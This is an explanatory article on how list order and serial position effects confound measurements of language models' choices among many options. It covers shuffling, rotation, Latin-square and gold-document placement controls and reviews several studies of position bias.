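# Serial position effects in long contexts as confounds when language models choose among many options

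## How the order of a list can pass for a preference

A serial position effect is a change in how a person or a language model uses or chooses an item because of its place in a sequence, regardless of its content. Psychologists described such effects in human memory long before language models existed. They matter for language models because developers now have models choose from long lists of search results, software tools, hotels or job applicants. If a model favours items near the top, someone who sees only its final picks can easily conclude that it prefers those items for their content and has rejected good items further down.

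### From a list to a prompt

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. In *Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 study of how models use long inputs, Liu, Lin and colleagues worked with windows of about 4,000 to 100,000 tokens, and windows have grown since. Everything the model should consider must fit in the window as text: the instructions, the user's request and the candidates, which are the passages, tools, products or people that the model may choose, rank or use.

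A program writes the candidates into the prompt one after another. A candidate's slot is its place in the list, counted from the start. Passages are usually written as a number followed by the text. The prompt in *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on open search agents, instructs the model to compare a list of passages and return only their numbers, best first. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of models that book hotels, uses cards in the style of a booking site. In one task, Option A is the voco Times Square South (three stars, 8.0 from guests, $148 a night) and Option B is the Kimpton Theta (four stars, 8.2, $281). Tool catalogues similarly list a name and a description for each tool. None of these formats has a neutral arrangement, because a prompt is a single sequence of text and one candidate has to come first.

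### The serial position curve

The vocabulary of serial position effects comes from free recall. *Specialized recall procedures* (Lohnas, Polyn and Kahana, 2026) describes this as a memory task in which people study a list of words and then name as many as they can in any order. In the classic experiment, from 1962, Bennet Murdock split 103 students into six groups and gave them lists of 10 to 40 words, at one word every second or every two seconds, according to Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*. Recall was high for roughly the last eight words and the first three or four, and nearly flat in between. In *The Atkinson-Shiffrin model is ill-defined*, Tarnow calculates from Murdock's data that students recalled the first word about 1.5 to 3.5 times as often as the worst-recalled word in the middle. Four years after Murdock, Glanzer and Cunitz made soldiers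 count aloud for 30 seconds before recalling a list. The advantage of the last words disappeared and the advantage of the first words stayed, which suggests that the two advantages have different causes. In *First direct evidence of two stages in free recall*, Tarnow (2016) reaches a similar view from the order in which Murdock's students recalled their words. On this account, the first three or so words recalled come from working memory, which favours the end of the list, and the later ones come from a separate stage that favours the beginning.

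Primacy is an advantage for items near the beginning of a list, and recency is an advantage for items near the end. A position curve plots accuracy, or how often a model picks an item, against the item's position. When both effects are present, the curve is U-shaped. Liu and colleagues found this shape in several language models when they moved one relevant document through a long input, and "lost in the middle" became the usual name for poorer use of information in the middle of the input.

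It is tempting to carry over the human explanation along with the human curve, but the two situations differ. Murdock's students heard each word once and it was gone. A Transformer, the design behind most language models, still has slot 11 available in its window when it answers. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, a later paper with the same main title, offer a different account. They trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns:

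- Models that had to reproduce the whole list tended to start from its beginning.
- Models that had to reproduce only the last few words did best near the end.
- Two versions of GPT-2 that trained on both jobs produced something close to the U.

Part of the primacy effect seems to come from the direction in which the models read. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so early tokens influence everything that follows. A T5 model, which reads its input in both directions, showed no primacy effect on the same task. These are toy tasks, and the largest model, Llama 3.2 1B, recalled nearly every word regardless of its position. The experiment shows one way a U-shaped recall curve can arise, but it doesn't establish how the curve arose in any commercial model.

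The U-shaped curve does not appear in every setup. *Lost at the End* (2026) gave ten passages to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images as well as text, and varied the position of the one containing the answer. Accuracy was 45.2% with that passage first, 32.3% with it in the middle and 28.6% with it last, so the model showed primacy but no recency. The prompt's wording and layout also affect the curve. In *Mixing Matters* (2026), a different prompt template cut a Transformer's measured primacy from 0.070 to 0.005. State-space models, which process text by updating a running summary, went from no primacy to 0.103 when the question appeared both before and after the documents. A position curve measured with one model and prompt is therefore weak evidence about a different model or prompt.

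### When slot and quality move together

A confound is a factor that varies with the one under study, so its effect gets credited to the wrong cause. Ordinary lists introduce one unintentionally. A search engine sorts by estimated relevance, so the top results tend to be better, and an agent that always picks the first will look like a decent judge of relevance. Position corresponds to alphabetical order in a registry sorted by name, and to age in one sorted by date. If the entries are sorted by date, a model that tends to pick from near the top will seem to prefer new or old entries, depending on the sort direction.

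In an invented example, a purchasing agent has to choose one of 20 suppliers from a list whose order never changes, with supplier A in slot 1. Over 100 runs the agent picks A 60 times, while random choice would give each supplier about 5 picks. This result combines any preference for A with any effect of slot 1, so it can look like a strong preference for A even if the slot caused it. Another 10,000 runs with the same list would only measure the combined effect more precisely.

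Now a program shuffles the suppliers before every run. A wins 8 of 100 runs, and whichever supplier is in slot 1 wins 58. Nearly all of A's earlier popularity came from its slot. It is hard to say whether A has any advantage of its own, because a supplier with none would still win 8 or more of 100 runs about one time in eight. The 8 wins also don't prove that the agent is indifferent to what A offers, since the slot probably decided most of the runs and left little room for content to matter. The original figure of 60 is still a fair forecast of A's sales as long as A keeps slot 1, but it mostly reflects the slot rather than A.

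Kireyev ran 28 models on 3,600 hotel choices, each in the original order and again with the options swapped. Five models picked the hotel in the earlier slot between 88% and 100% of the time. Kireyev calls these models position-locked and declines to estimate preferences for them. If the test had used only one order, each of the five would have appeared to have firm preferences among New York hotels, but those preferences would have reflected the order of the options in the file.

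The opposite error is harder to notice, because nothing in the results looks odd. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that supplier K sits in slot 11 of a fixed list and sells the same parts as everyone else at two thirds of the price. The buyer has asked for the cheapest offer, yet K wins only 1 run in 100. An analyst might conclude that the agent distrusts K, or low prices in general, and search K's description for the reason. But when K moves to slot 1, it wins 95 runs in 100, while an ordinary supplier in that slot wins about 58. The agent does respond to a low price, but K's text barely affected its choice when K was in slot 11.

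If a list is ranked, its order carries information, and leaning towards the top is sensible. Liu and colleagues considered this explanation because their irrelevant documents stood in order of decreasing relevance, and a model might have learned from its training text that search results usually come that way. They tried a random order, told the models that it was random, and saw the same trends. Learned trust in rankings is therefore an unlikely explanation for their result. It could still influence an agent that is looking at a real search page, but an agent that picks the top hotel because it trusts the ranking reveals nothing about its taste in hotels.

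### Three routes from slot to choice

The 58 wins for slot 1 could come about in at least three ways, and a count of wins does not separate them.

The agent may make poor use of the text in some slots, so that descriptions in the middle have little influence on the answer even though all 20 are in the window. *Lost at the End* measures this kind of failure, because each question has a known answer and only the slot of the useful passage changes. A similar control for the supplier case would add a plainly right candidate, such as an offer at half the usual price, and move it through the list. If the agent takes the offer in slot 1 but misses it in slot 11, it is making poor use of the text in slot 11. Shuffling would stop this from favouring any particular supplier on average, but in any single run the agent would still overlook good offers in bad slots.

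The agent may instead use every description well, find the suppliers about equally good, and let the slot break the tie. In that case the planted bargain wins in any slot, and slot 1 has an advantage only among near-equals. Kireyev's regression builds in this pattern by giving the hotel in the first slot a constant bonus, which easily changes a choice between similar hotels but has little effect when one is much better. The buyer loses little from such tie-breaking, but the sellers may lose a lot, since one of several equivalent firms gets most of the orders because of its position in the list. It helps to randomise the order, or to run each choice in several orders and pool the answers, and then to check whether the slot's advantage shrinks as the gap in quality grows.

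The remaining possibility is that the agent never gets to the later candidates. This can happen only when the agent works step by step, opening some results and not others. Such setups are ordinary. In *Question's Gambit* (2026), a paper on search agents, the instructions require the agent to make a further call to see results beyond the fifth and another to read any document in full. If the agent never asks for more results, a candidate in slot 11 loses without the model having seen any of it.

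*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) gives a clear example. Agents answered questions about fictional worlds using at most three actions, where each search or opened document counted as one. The first page of results listed one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer, and one neutral document. When the misleading document was listed first, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 didn't open the right document in 142 of 200 trials, and it adopted the wrong answer in 43% of those. In the 58 trials where it opened the right document, it never adopted the wrong answer. Opus 5 chose which documents to open, so the two groups of trials were not randomly assigned, but the contrast is hard to explain if the problem was how the model used text it had already read. When Xiao and Yu put the full text of all the evidence in the prompt, they detected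 no effect of order in nine of their ten models. That version also differed from the search task in that the model didn't have to use actions to open documents and the rest of the evidence was reshuffled.

When an agent stops early, planting a bargain in the list is not enough by itself. If the agent misses the bargain in slot 11, it could have read that option poorly or never opened it. To distinguish the two, the researcher needs a record of what the agent opened and a comparison run in which the full text of every candidate is already in the prompt.

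A model that stops early can also favour an option because of when it arrives rather than where it is listed. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which a customer's agent searches for businesses, writes to some of them, receives proposals and pays. Most models wrote to only a small fraction of the businesses on their list, however long the list was. All of them showed a severe bias towards the first proposal to arrive, which made a fast reply worth 10 to 30 times as much as quality. The first proposal may come from a business anywhere on the list, so an experimenter who only shuffled the search results would leave this bias in place and might well report that order had no effect.

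The routes can also operate together. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in 181 trials where the misleading one was at the top of the list, but it still adopted the wrong answer in 66% of them. Getting that model to open more documents would therefore help fairly little.

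## What shuffling and placement controls can identify

The supplier example fits a statistical model that economists use for choices among products. Each item i has a value v(i), which is how much its content appeals to the agent. Each slot s has an effect b(s), which is the advantage or handicap of standing there. An item's utility is the sum of the two plus random noise:

U = v(i) + b(s) + noise

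The agent picks the item with the highest utility. If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve that makes the algebra come out neatly), the probability of picking item i is

P(i) = exp[v(i) + b(slot of i)] / sum over all items j of exp[v(j) + b(slot of j)]

This is the logit choice model. With two options, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is the difference in their values plus the difference in their slot effects. A log-odds of 0 means a 50% chance of choosing A, 1 means 73%, and 4 means 98%.

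The formula only approximates how human shoppers choose, but Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that it is exact for a language model that must answer with a single token, such as an option's letter. The model computes a score for every possible token and draws one with probability proportional to exp(score/temperature). This is the same formula, with the scores as utilities and the temperature setting the amount of noise. Splitting a score neatly into a value and a slot effect is still an assumption, and it sometimes fails.

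### Why one order is not enough

In the fixed list of 20 suppliers, supplier A was in slot 1 and was chosen in 60 of 100 runs. If the other 19 are equivalent, A's value and slot effect together must exceed theirs by 3.35. The data determine only this total. They are consistent with an extra value of 3.35 and no slot effect, a slot effect of 3.35 and no extra value, or an extra value of 5 and a slot effect of −1.65.

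Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, prove the same thing for models of clicks on search results. If every document keeps one rank, an analyst can add a constant to a rank's effect, subtract it from the value of the document there, and predict exactly the same clicks. Building on an earlier theorem, they also show that an analyst can separate item values from slot effects if all the slots are linked, directly or through other slots. Two slots are directly linked when the same item has appeared in both. One constant remains arbitrary and is usually fixed by setting the effect of slot 1 to zero.

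By this rule, two orders can be enough. Moving each of the 20 suppliers down one slot, and the last to the front, connects every slot to the next. Reversing the list doesn't work, because it connects slot 1 only to slot 20, slot 2 only to slot 19 and so on, which leaves ten separate pairs. The suppliers in slots 10 and 11 also stay in the middle, so an agent with a U-shaped position curve would neglect them in both orders.

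Two orders are the minimum, though. They leave no data for testing whether values and slot effects are additive, and estimation errors accumulate from slot to slot.

### What each control balances

Researchers usually run more orders than that. The main designs differ in what they balance and in how many prompts they need for one set of items:

| Control | What it balances | What it leaves | Orders for 5 items | Orders for 20 items |
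|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair shown separately, in both orders | The two slots | Effects that arise only in long lists | 20 | 380 |
| Original and reversed list | Which of two items comes first | Edges against middle | 2 | 2 |
| Rotation | Each item in each slot | Neighbours; which of two items comes first | 5 | 20 |
| Rotation, forwards and backwards | Slots; which of two items comes first | Neighbours | 10 | 40 |
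| Latin square balanced for neighbours | Slots and immediate neighbours | Wider arrangements | 10 | 20 |
| Random permutations | Everything, on average | Chance imbalances | Any number | Any number |
| All permutations | Everything | Nothing | 120 | About 2.4 × 10^18 |
| One target moved through every slot | The target's slot | Preferences among the other items | 5 | 20 |

Rotation means moving every item along by one slot until each has held every slot once. It needs only one run per item, but it barely changes which items are next to each other. With 20 suppliers, supplier 2 comes directly after supplier 1 in 19 of the 20 orders. Suppose these two are equally good, the rest are useless, and the agent takes the first good one it reads. The agent then picks supplier 1 in 19 of the 20 runs, because supplier 2 comes before supplier 1 only when it is first in the list. This looks like a strong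 preference for supplier 1, even though both have held every slot exactly once.

Adding the backward rotations fixes this. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a study of models that grade answers by picking a score from a list, uses five forward and five backward rotations for five scores, so each score appears in each position twice. For any two scores, each comes before the other in half the orders, but scores that were neighbours in the original list are still adjacent in eight of the ten.

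A Latin square is a set of orders in which each item holds each slot once. Rotation produces the simplest kind. In some squares, every item also immediately follows every other item equally often. A single square can achieve this for 20 items, but five items need two squares. *CCD-Bench* (2025) uses a Latin square to study how 17 models choose among ten answers to a dilemma, each reflecting a different cultural region. If slots made no difference, each answer would get 10% of its picks from each slot, but the answer for Confucian Asia got 15.6% of its picks from slot 1. The paper classes the slot effects as negligible by a standard measure of association and attributes their small size to the Latin square. However, a Latin square only spreads the advantage of slot 1 evenly over the ten answers, which protects a comparison of their totals but doesn't make a model less sensitive to slots. Pooling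 the 17 models may also hide opposite slot effects in individual models.

Random permutations suit long lists and balance everything in the long run, but the balance can be poor over a few runs. With 20 random orders of 20 suppliers, a given supplier has a 36% chance of never appearing in slot 1. An easy compromise is to shuffle the list, rotate it through every starting position, then shuffle again and repeat. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes et al., 2025) uses random shuffling for eight products and estimates slot effects together with product effects.

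Short lists can be tested in every order. *Hearing the Order* (2025) does this for models that answer questions about audio, taking a majority vote over the answers. Rotation gave higher accuracy than the original order, and running all permutations raised it further. The further gain may not come from covering every order, because the full set also has more votes, and more votes can raise accuracy even when order has no effect.

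Moving one target through the list answers a narrower question. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) places the correct option of a multiple-choice question in each of the K positions, using K prompts. The position curve shows at which positions the model finds or uses the correct option. It can't show which of several acceptable suppliers the model prefers, because only one option is correct.

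Buchanan and Foster add a control in which Option A and Option B describe the same investment portfolio, so any preference must come from the slot or its letter. Replacing A and B with random labels made no meaningful difference. Several models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4, put practically all their probability on one of the two identical options. This result measures the slot effect when content gives no reason to choose, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is when the options differ.

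### What an average over both orders hides

Imagine three agents that choose between two suppliers, A and B, many times in each order. The first is position-locked and always chooses slot 1. The second is indifferent and chooses at random. The third prefers A and always chooses it. Averaged over both orders, A gets 50% from the first agent, 50% from the second and 100% from the third, so averaging hides the difference between the first two.

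The researcher can distinguish them by matching each run with its swapped version and counting how often the same supplier wins both times. The rate is 0% for the locked agent, 50% for the coin-flipper and 100% for the agent with a firm preference. If the count covers many pairs of suppliers, a rate of 50% is ambiguous, since an agent could be firm about half of them and locked on the rest. Separating the cases where slot 1 wins twice from those where slot 2 does helps, because a coin-flipper produces both equally often, while an agent that locks on slot 1 produces only the first kind.

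In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) applied this breakdown to an experiment in which five models chose between human and AI-written descriptions of the same product, paper or film. In the 27 sets of runs with the necessary records, the share of items for which the same slot won both times ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. Żatuchin counts all of these items as decided by position. Some may be noise, since a model choosing at random would pick the same slot twice for about half the items. But the first description won between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the set, and random choice wouldn't produce rates that far from 50%.

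Averaging has a second drawback, even when the agent has a real preference. Suppose A's value exceeds B's by 1 on the log-odds scale, and being listed first rather than second adds 3.

- With no slot effect, A would win 73% of the time.
- When A stands first, the log-odds are 1 + 3 = 4 and A wins 98%.
- When A stands second, they are 1 − 3 = −2 and A wins 12%.

The average is 55%. Swapping has removed the bias towards either supplier, but it has also made a clear preference look close to indifference. The 55% figure is the right forecast of A's sales on a shuffled page, but it greatly understates the agent's preference for A.

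Discarding the matched runs where the slot decided the choice overstates the preference for A. If the noise in the two orders is independent, A wins in both orders in 11.7% of matched runs and B does in 1.6%. A's share of these consistent results is 88%, the share a value difference of 2 would give, so discarding the rest doubles the apparent value difference.

Averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages gives the right answer. The mean of 4 and −2 is 1, which converts back to 73%. Buchanan and Foster use this correction. It requires the slot effect to be the same in both orders of a pair, though the effect may differ between pairs. When answers are sampled, an option that always or never wins has infinite log-odds, so researchers generally fit a regression with a slot term, as Kireyev does for hotels.

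The same arithmetic limits a proof in *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models update beliefs. The proof shows that rotating options through every slot cancels slot effects exactly if each slot adds a fixed amount to the probability of whatever option is in it. Probabilities sum to one in any order, so these amounts sum to zero and cancel when each option's probability is averaged across the slots. Five options then need five prompts instead of the 120 needed to cover every order. However, a slot can't add 20 percentage points to an option that already has 95%, so the assumption fails when preferences or slot effects are strong. Rotation then still puts each option in every slot equally often, but it compresses the differences between options.

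Compression can even create a difference between groups, such as a model's apparent bias against its own writing. In Żatuchin's data, Llama 3.1 70B picked the AI-written product description 63% of the time when it had written that description itself, 19.5 points below its average for descriptions by other models. The same slot won both times for 72% of its own items, against 26% of the others, which pulled the figure for its own descriptions closer to 50%. Among items with consistent choices, the gap was 1.9 points in favor of its own descriptions. Żatuchin recommends recording the slot of every choice and modelling the compression rather than deleting the affected items.

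The influence of slot position depends on how close the options are. Buchanan and Foster showed seven open-weight models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same slot each time. This happened in 0 of 1,260 pairs when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of pairs they had matched to be equally attractive. Gemma 4, which strongly favored one slot when the portfolios were identical, chose the same slot in only 4.4% of the trade-off pairs. This pattern fits a slot effect that mostly breaks ties.

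But the effect varied with the pairs tested. For Qwen 3 8B, the estimated advantage of the first option was +0.30 on one selection of portfolio pairs and about −0.99 on others drawn at random. A single slot term is therefore an average over whichever pairs the researcher included.

### When the agent does not read the middle

An additive slot term gives each slot a fixed bonus or handicap and assumes that content has the same influence in every slot. That assumption fails if the agent doesn't read some slots at all. In the earlier invented example, an ordinary supplier won 58 runs in 100 from slot 1, which leaves about 2 for each of the other slots. K, the supplier with the low price, won 95 from slot 1, so the low price multiplies K's odds by about 14. The additive model applies that multiplier in every slot and predicts about 24 wins for K in slot 11, but K won only 1.

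A handicap for slot 11 can't explain this, because ordinary suppliers do no worse there than in slot 12. The slot instead changes how much an item's content counts, so a better model multiplies the item's value by a number that depends on the slot. That number is close to one where the agent reads carefully and zero where it reads nothing. Click researchers make a similar assumption, called the examination hypothesis, that users click a result only if they looked at it and found it attractive.

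Estimating those weights requires items of clearly different value in every slot. If all the suppliers are nearly equal, an agent that ignores the middle and an agent that reads it but breaks ties towards the edges will produce almost the same data. Shuffling alone still shows how often K wins in a random order, whichever model is right, but it doesn't show whether K lost because of its offer or because the agent didn't read it.

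### How many observations there really are

Running 100 supplier lists in 20 orders each yields 2,000 choices, but they aren't independent, because the 20 choices from one list share the same suppliers, descriptions and request. If the correlation between choices from the same list is 0.5, the effective sample size is about 190, by the standard design effect formula. Repeating an identical prompt at temperature zero may add no information.

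Treating individual choices as independent can greatly overstate the evidence, as Żatuchin's reanalysis of whether models favour their own writing over that of other models shows. A regression on individual choices gave a pooled effect 3.9 standard errors from zero, which would normally count as very strong evidence. But results varied across combinations of writer and chooser about four times as much as they would if choices were independent, and a test that compared those combinations gave a p-value of 0.14.

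More runs of the same kind would help little compared with adding models. Żatuchin calculates that in a future study with five models, increasing the number of choices per combination from 200 to 3,000 would raise the chance of detecting a five-point effect from 66% to 85%. Using eight models, still with 200 choices per combination, would achieve about the same.

Kireyev handles the problem by resampling whole hotel pairs, with all their repetitions, when estimating uncertainty. A related precaution is to validate any method on orders that were not used to tune it.

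### Shuffle tests that find nothing

When shuffling the options once produces no significant change in accuracy, the test may only have been too small to detect one, yet many papers conclude that order doesn't matter. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models questions from the American law school admission test, with the five answer choices in their original order and in one shuffled order. On a recent test of 77 questions, one of the two small models, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B, went from 53.2% to 64.9% after shuffling, a rise of nearly 12 points that was not significant (p = 0.078). On 1,037 questions from ten older tests, the same model scored 63.2% and 63.1%, so the rise was probably noise, but this could not have been determined from the 77 questions alone.

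An equivalence test is more useful because it checks whether the data rule out a change larger than a margin the researcher chose in advance, here two percentage points either way. At the usual 5% level, a model passes if the 90% confidence interval for the change fits inside the margin. On the 1,037 questions, shuffling turned three of GPT-5's right answers wrong and two wrong answers right. An interval calculated from those counts runs from about −0.5 to +0.3 points, well inside the margin. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all three of Ku's equivalence tests.

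DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B passed none of them, although its accuracy changed little, from 56.7% to 57.5%. Shuffling changed 308 of its results, 150 for the worse and 158 for the better, and the interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −2.0 to +3.6 points. Its shuffle test was not significant (p = 0.69), but the data don't establish that order is harmless.

Equal accuracy can also hide a position bias. If the right answers are spread evenly over the five letters in both versions, a model that always answers A scores about 20% each time and appears unbiased. Ku therefore also checked how often the model chose each letter and found no significant departure from an even spread. The 308 changes could still reflect either order or chance, and repeating the test in the original order helps to distinguish the two. When Ku sampled this model five times per question, it gave the same answer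 all five times on only 35% of questions, so chance could plausibly explain most of the changes.

These results cover short lists with one right answer, which the strongest models nearly always give. Buchanan and Foster found no order effect in the comparable case, when one portfolio was plainly better, but a large effect when the portfolios were equally good. Ku's equivalence results therefore shouldn't carry over to a choice among 20 similar suppliers.

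### A finding that survived the shuffle

Order controls can also strengthen a conclusion. In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that process video, sound and text notice a false detail in a question. For example, a question might mention a man's blue shirt when the film clip shows a maroon one. Models could choose one of four answers to the question as posed, option E to reject the visual detail, or option F to reject the audio detail. Seven of the eight open-source models rejected at most 16.2% of the false visual details and 6.6% of the false audio details.

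The rejection options, E and F, were always listed last, so the models might have been neglecting the last two positions. Nguyen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with three random shuffles of all six options. The same seven models still rejected no more than 13.3% of the false visual details and 15.9% of the false audio details. The main conclusion, that these models rarely reject a false premise, therefore doesn't depend on where the rejection options are listed.

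Some narrower findings did depend on the option order. Four models never chose the audio rejection in the fixed order, but all four sometimes did after shuffling, with Video-SALMONN-2 rising from 0% to 15.9%. Qwen3-Omni, the exception among the eight, fell from 72.8% to 43.5% on false visual details. Nguyen and colleagues write that every model remained worse at catching false audio than false visual details, but in their shuffled results Baichuan-Omni-1.5 scored 9.3% on both and Video-SALMONN-2 did better on audio.

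### Learning from lists that nobody shuffled

A company that runs a purchasing agent may have millions of logged choices but no experiment. Researchers who study search clicks have dealt with this problem for years. A common remedy is propensity weighting, which weights each click by the inverse of the probability that the user looked at that slot. If users look at slot 5 a fifth as often as slot 1, a click in slot 5 counts five times as much. Estimating that ratio is difficult and typically requires data on the same item in more than one slot.

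Logs sometimes contain the same item in different positions by accident, for instance because a ranking changed. Hager and colleagues show that similar items can also be used in place of identical ones. If two hotels with nearly the same price and rating appear in slots 2 and 9, the difference in their clicks is some evidence of how the slots affect clicks. This works only if small differences between items make small differences to their value, and it gets harder as the number of attributes grows, because fewer items are close on all of them.

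In simulations with a million search sessions, Hager and colleagues recovered the true slot effects from a ranking that never changed, as long as their model of relevance had the right form. They then let the ranking use 136 features of each document but gave the analyst's model only 100. The estimated slot effects were then wrong, and the errors grew as the ranking varied less. A supplier registry could have the same problem if it sorts by a delivery record that the analyst never sees.

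In such cases, Hager and colleagues propose instead weighting each record in inverse proportion to how often its document appeared in that slot. This reduced the distortion when the ranking varied at least a little. It did not help when the ranking was fixed, because reweighting cannot supply data for placements that never occurred.

A small sample with randomised order can make a large log of choices much more informative. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studies how agents and people choose songs. In one condition, the list is sorted by popularity and shows how many others recommended each song, so a popular song benefits from both its count and its position. In other conditions, each participant sees the songs in a different random order, so the preference for early positions can be measured on its own. This preference was far stronger in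 people than in most of the models, which suggests that position explains more of people's tendency to choose popular songs than of most models'. This inference assumes that the preference stays the same when the counts are visible, which may not be true, as the paper's discussion acknowledges.

Where shuffling every list is impractical, the order can vary by group instead, as it does in California's elections. The state arranges the names on its ballots by a randomly drawn alphabet, and in statewide races it rotates the candidates from one Assembly district to the next. Researchers can then compare a candidate's vote share in districts where the name came first with the share in districts where it came lower down. Everyone in a district sees the same order, so the analysis has to treat districts, not individual voters, as the independent units. A marketplace could do the same with regions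 or days, but it would have far fewer independent observations than sales.

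## Moving one relevant document through a long input

The most direct way to test whether a model uses its whole input is to move the one document it needs. A researcher takes a question with a known answer and a list of documents, exactly one of which contains the answer. That one is the gold document, and the rest are distractors, which look relevant but don't answer the question. The researcher moves the gold document from slot to slot and plots accuracy against its slot. The question and the distractors stay the same, and the distractors stay in the same order, though some shift by one slot to make room. If accuracy falls when the gold document moves from slot 1 to slot 10, the move caused the fall.

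Two extra prompts make the curve easier to interpret. A prompt without the gold document gives a floor, which is how well the model can do from memory and guessing. A prompt with only the gold document gives a ceiling, because the model gets some questions wrong even with no other documents present.

### The 2023 result

Liu and colleagues used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, with answers that annotators had marked in Wikipedia. Each input held 10, 20 or 30 documents, each a Wikipedia passage of at most 100 tokens. The distractors were the passages without the answer that a search system rated most relevant.

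OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no documents and 88.3% with only the gold document. In a full list, its accuracy could drop by more than 20 points as the gold document moved away from the edges, and at the worst positions in lists of 20 and 30 documents it scored below 56.1%. Overlooking the gold document can't fully explain this, because a model that ignored every document would still have scored 56.1%. The distractors must have made it miss some questions that it could answer without any documents.

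Liu and colleagues also replaced the documents with 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, then gave the model one identifier and asked for the other in its pair. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, but GPT-3.5-Turbo again did worst when the pair was in the middle. This task only requires finding an exact match and copying the identifier paired with it, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's difficulty was not limited to comprehension. A larger context window didn't help, as the 4,000-token and 16,000-token versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo had almost identical accuracy at each position on inputs that fit in both.

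### Smaller gaps in newer models

Yining Li and colleagues ran a similar test on much newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They used lists of 20 documents, with the gold document in slot 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20, and 500 questions in each of four languages. The models ranged from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion. The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy differed between its best and worst slots without extended reasoning.

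| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

These gaps are far smaller than the 20-point gap of 2023, but some of the apparent progress may come from the newer test being easier. Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random from the same dataset, so most had little to do with the question.

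Some of the remaining gap may be noise. Each accuracy is an estimate from 500 answers, and the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if slots don't matter. Suppose that a model's answers to one fifth of the questions are right or wrong with equal probability, independently each time the order changes, and that its other answers never change. With no slot effect, the best and worst of five slots will then differ by 2.3 points on average, and by 3.9 points or more in one test out of 20. The six models above Qwen3-8B in the table's order of size have English gaps of 2.1 to 2.8 points, so the size of those gaps alone is poor evidence of a slot effect. The gaps may still be genuine, since Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals and the real share of unstable answers could be lower than one in five.

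Noise is a much less likely explanation for Qwen3-1.7B. Its gaps were 6.7 to 9.8 points, while the expected gap would be 5.2 points even if all 500 of its answers were coin flips.

The shape of the curves is better evidence of a middle loss than the size of the gaps. Li and colleagues report that most models did best with the gold document near the beginning or end, and noise alone would not tend to put the low points in the middle. A small middle loss is therefore probably real in many of these models, although they all answered the same questions, so some of the same chance results could appear in several models.

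In English, Chinese and Spanish, the gap shrinks as Qwen3 models grow from 1.7 to 8 to 32 billion parameters. Above that size there is no clear trend. Both DeepSeek models have larger gaps in Arabic than Qwen3-8B does, which a test in English alone would have missed.

The effect of reasoning is harder to judge. Li and colleagues found that the position curves of DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 became flatter in "thinking" mode, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Comparing the same model with and without the mode is a good control. But their conclusion that thinking models are nearly immune to position bias is based on two models from one company, and both already had small gaps between positions in English without thinking.

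Li and colleagues also examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking on. They found that the ordinary mode had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 and to pick out the most relevant document in 18. They left the other 22 unexplained. Because they selected the questions by total score over the five slots, the breakdown helps explain the higher accuracy more than the flatter curve.

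Short lists of answer options gave larger effects. On four-option exam questions in English, Qwen3-1.7B's gap was 15.3 points when it answered directly and 5.1 when the prompt told it to think step by step. The same instruction cut DeepSeek-V4's gap from 8.1 to 1.5 but left GPT-5.2's at 3.6. On the Chinese version, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning, so neither scale nor a reasoning prompt guarantees a small gap.

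### Inputs above 100,000 tokens

A list of 20 short passages is very short by current standards. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (McKinnon, 2025), a paper from Google, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on inputs up to 92% of its limit of about a million tokens. McKinnon spaced 20 invented snippets of dialogue evenly throughout the scripts of the sitcom *Friends*. In one of them, Joey has signed up for banjo lessons. With thinking off, the model answered all 26 questions about the snippets correctly in a single reply at each of seven input lengths.

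This test is too small to rule out a minor loss in the middle, but it does rule out one like GPT-3.5's. About nine questions concerned the middle third of the script. With a 20-point loss there, the model should have missed about two at each length, but it missed none at any length. However, the task was easy because each fact was unique, nothing in the script contradicted it, and the questions were direct.

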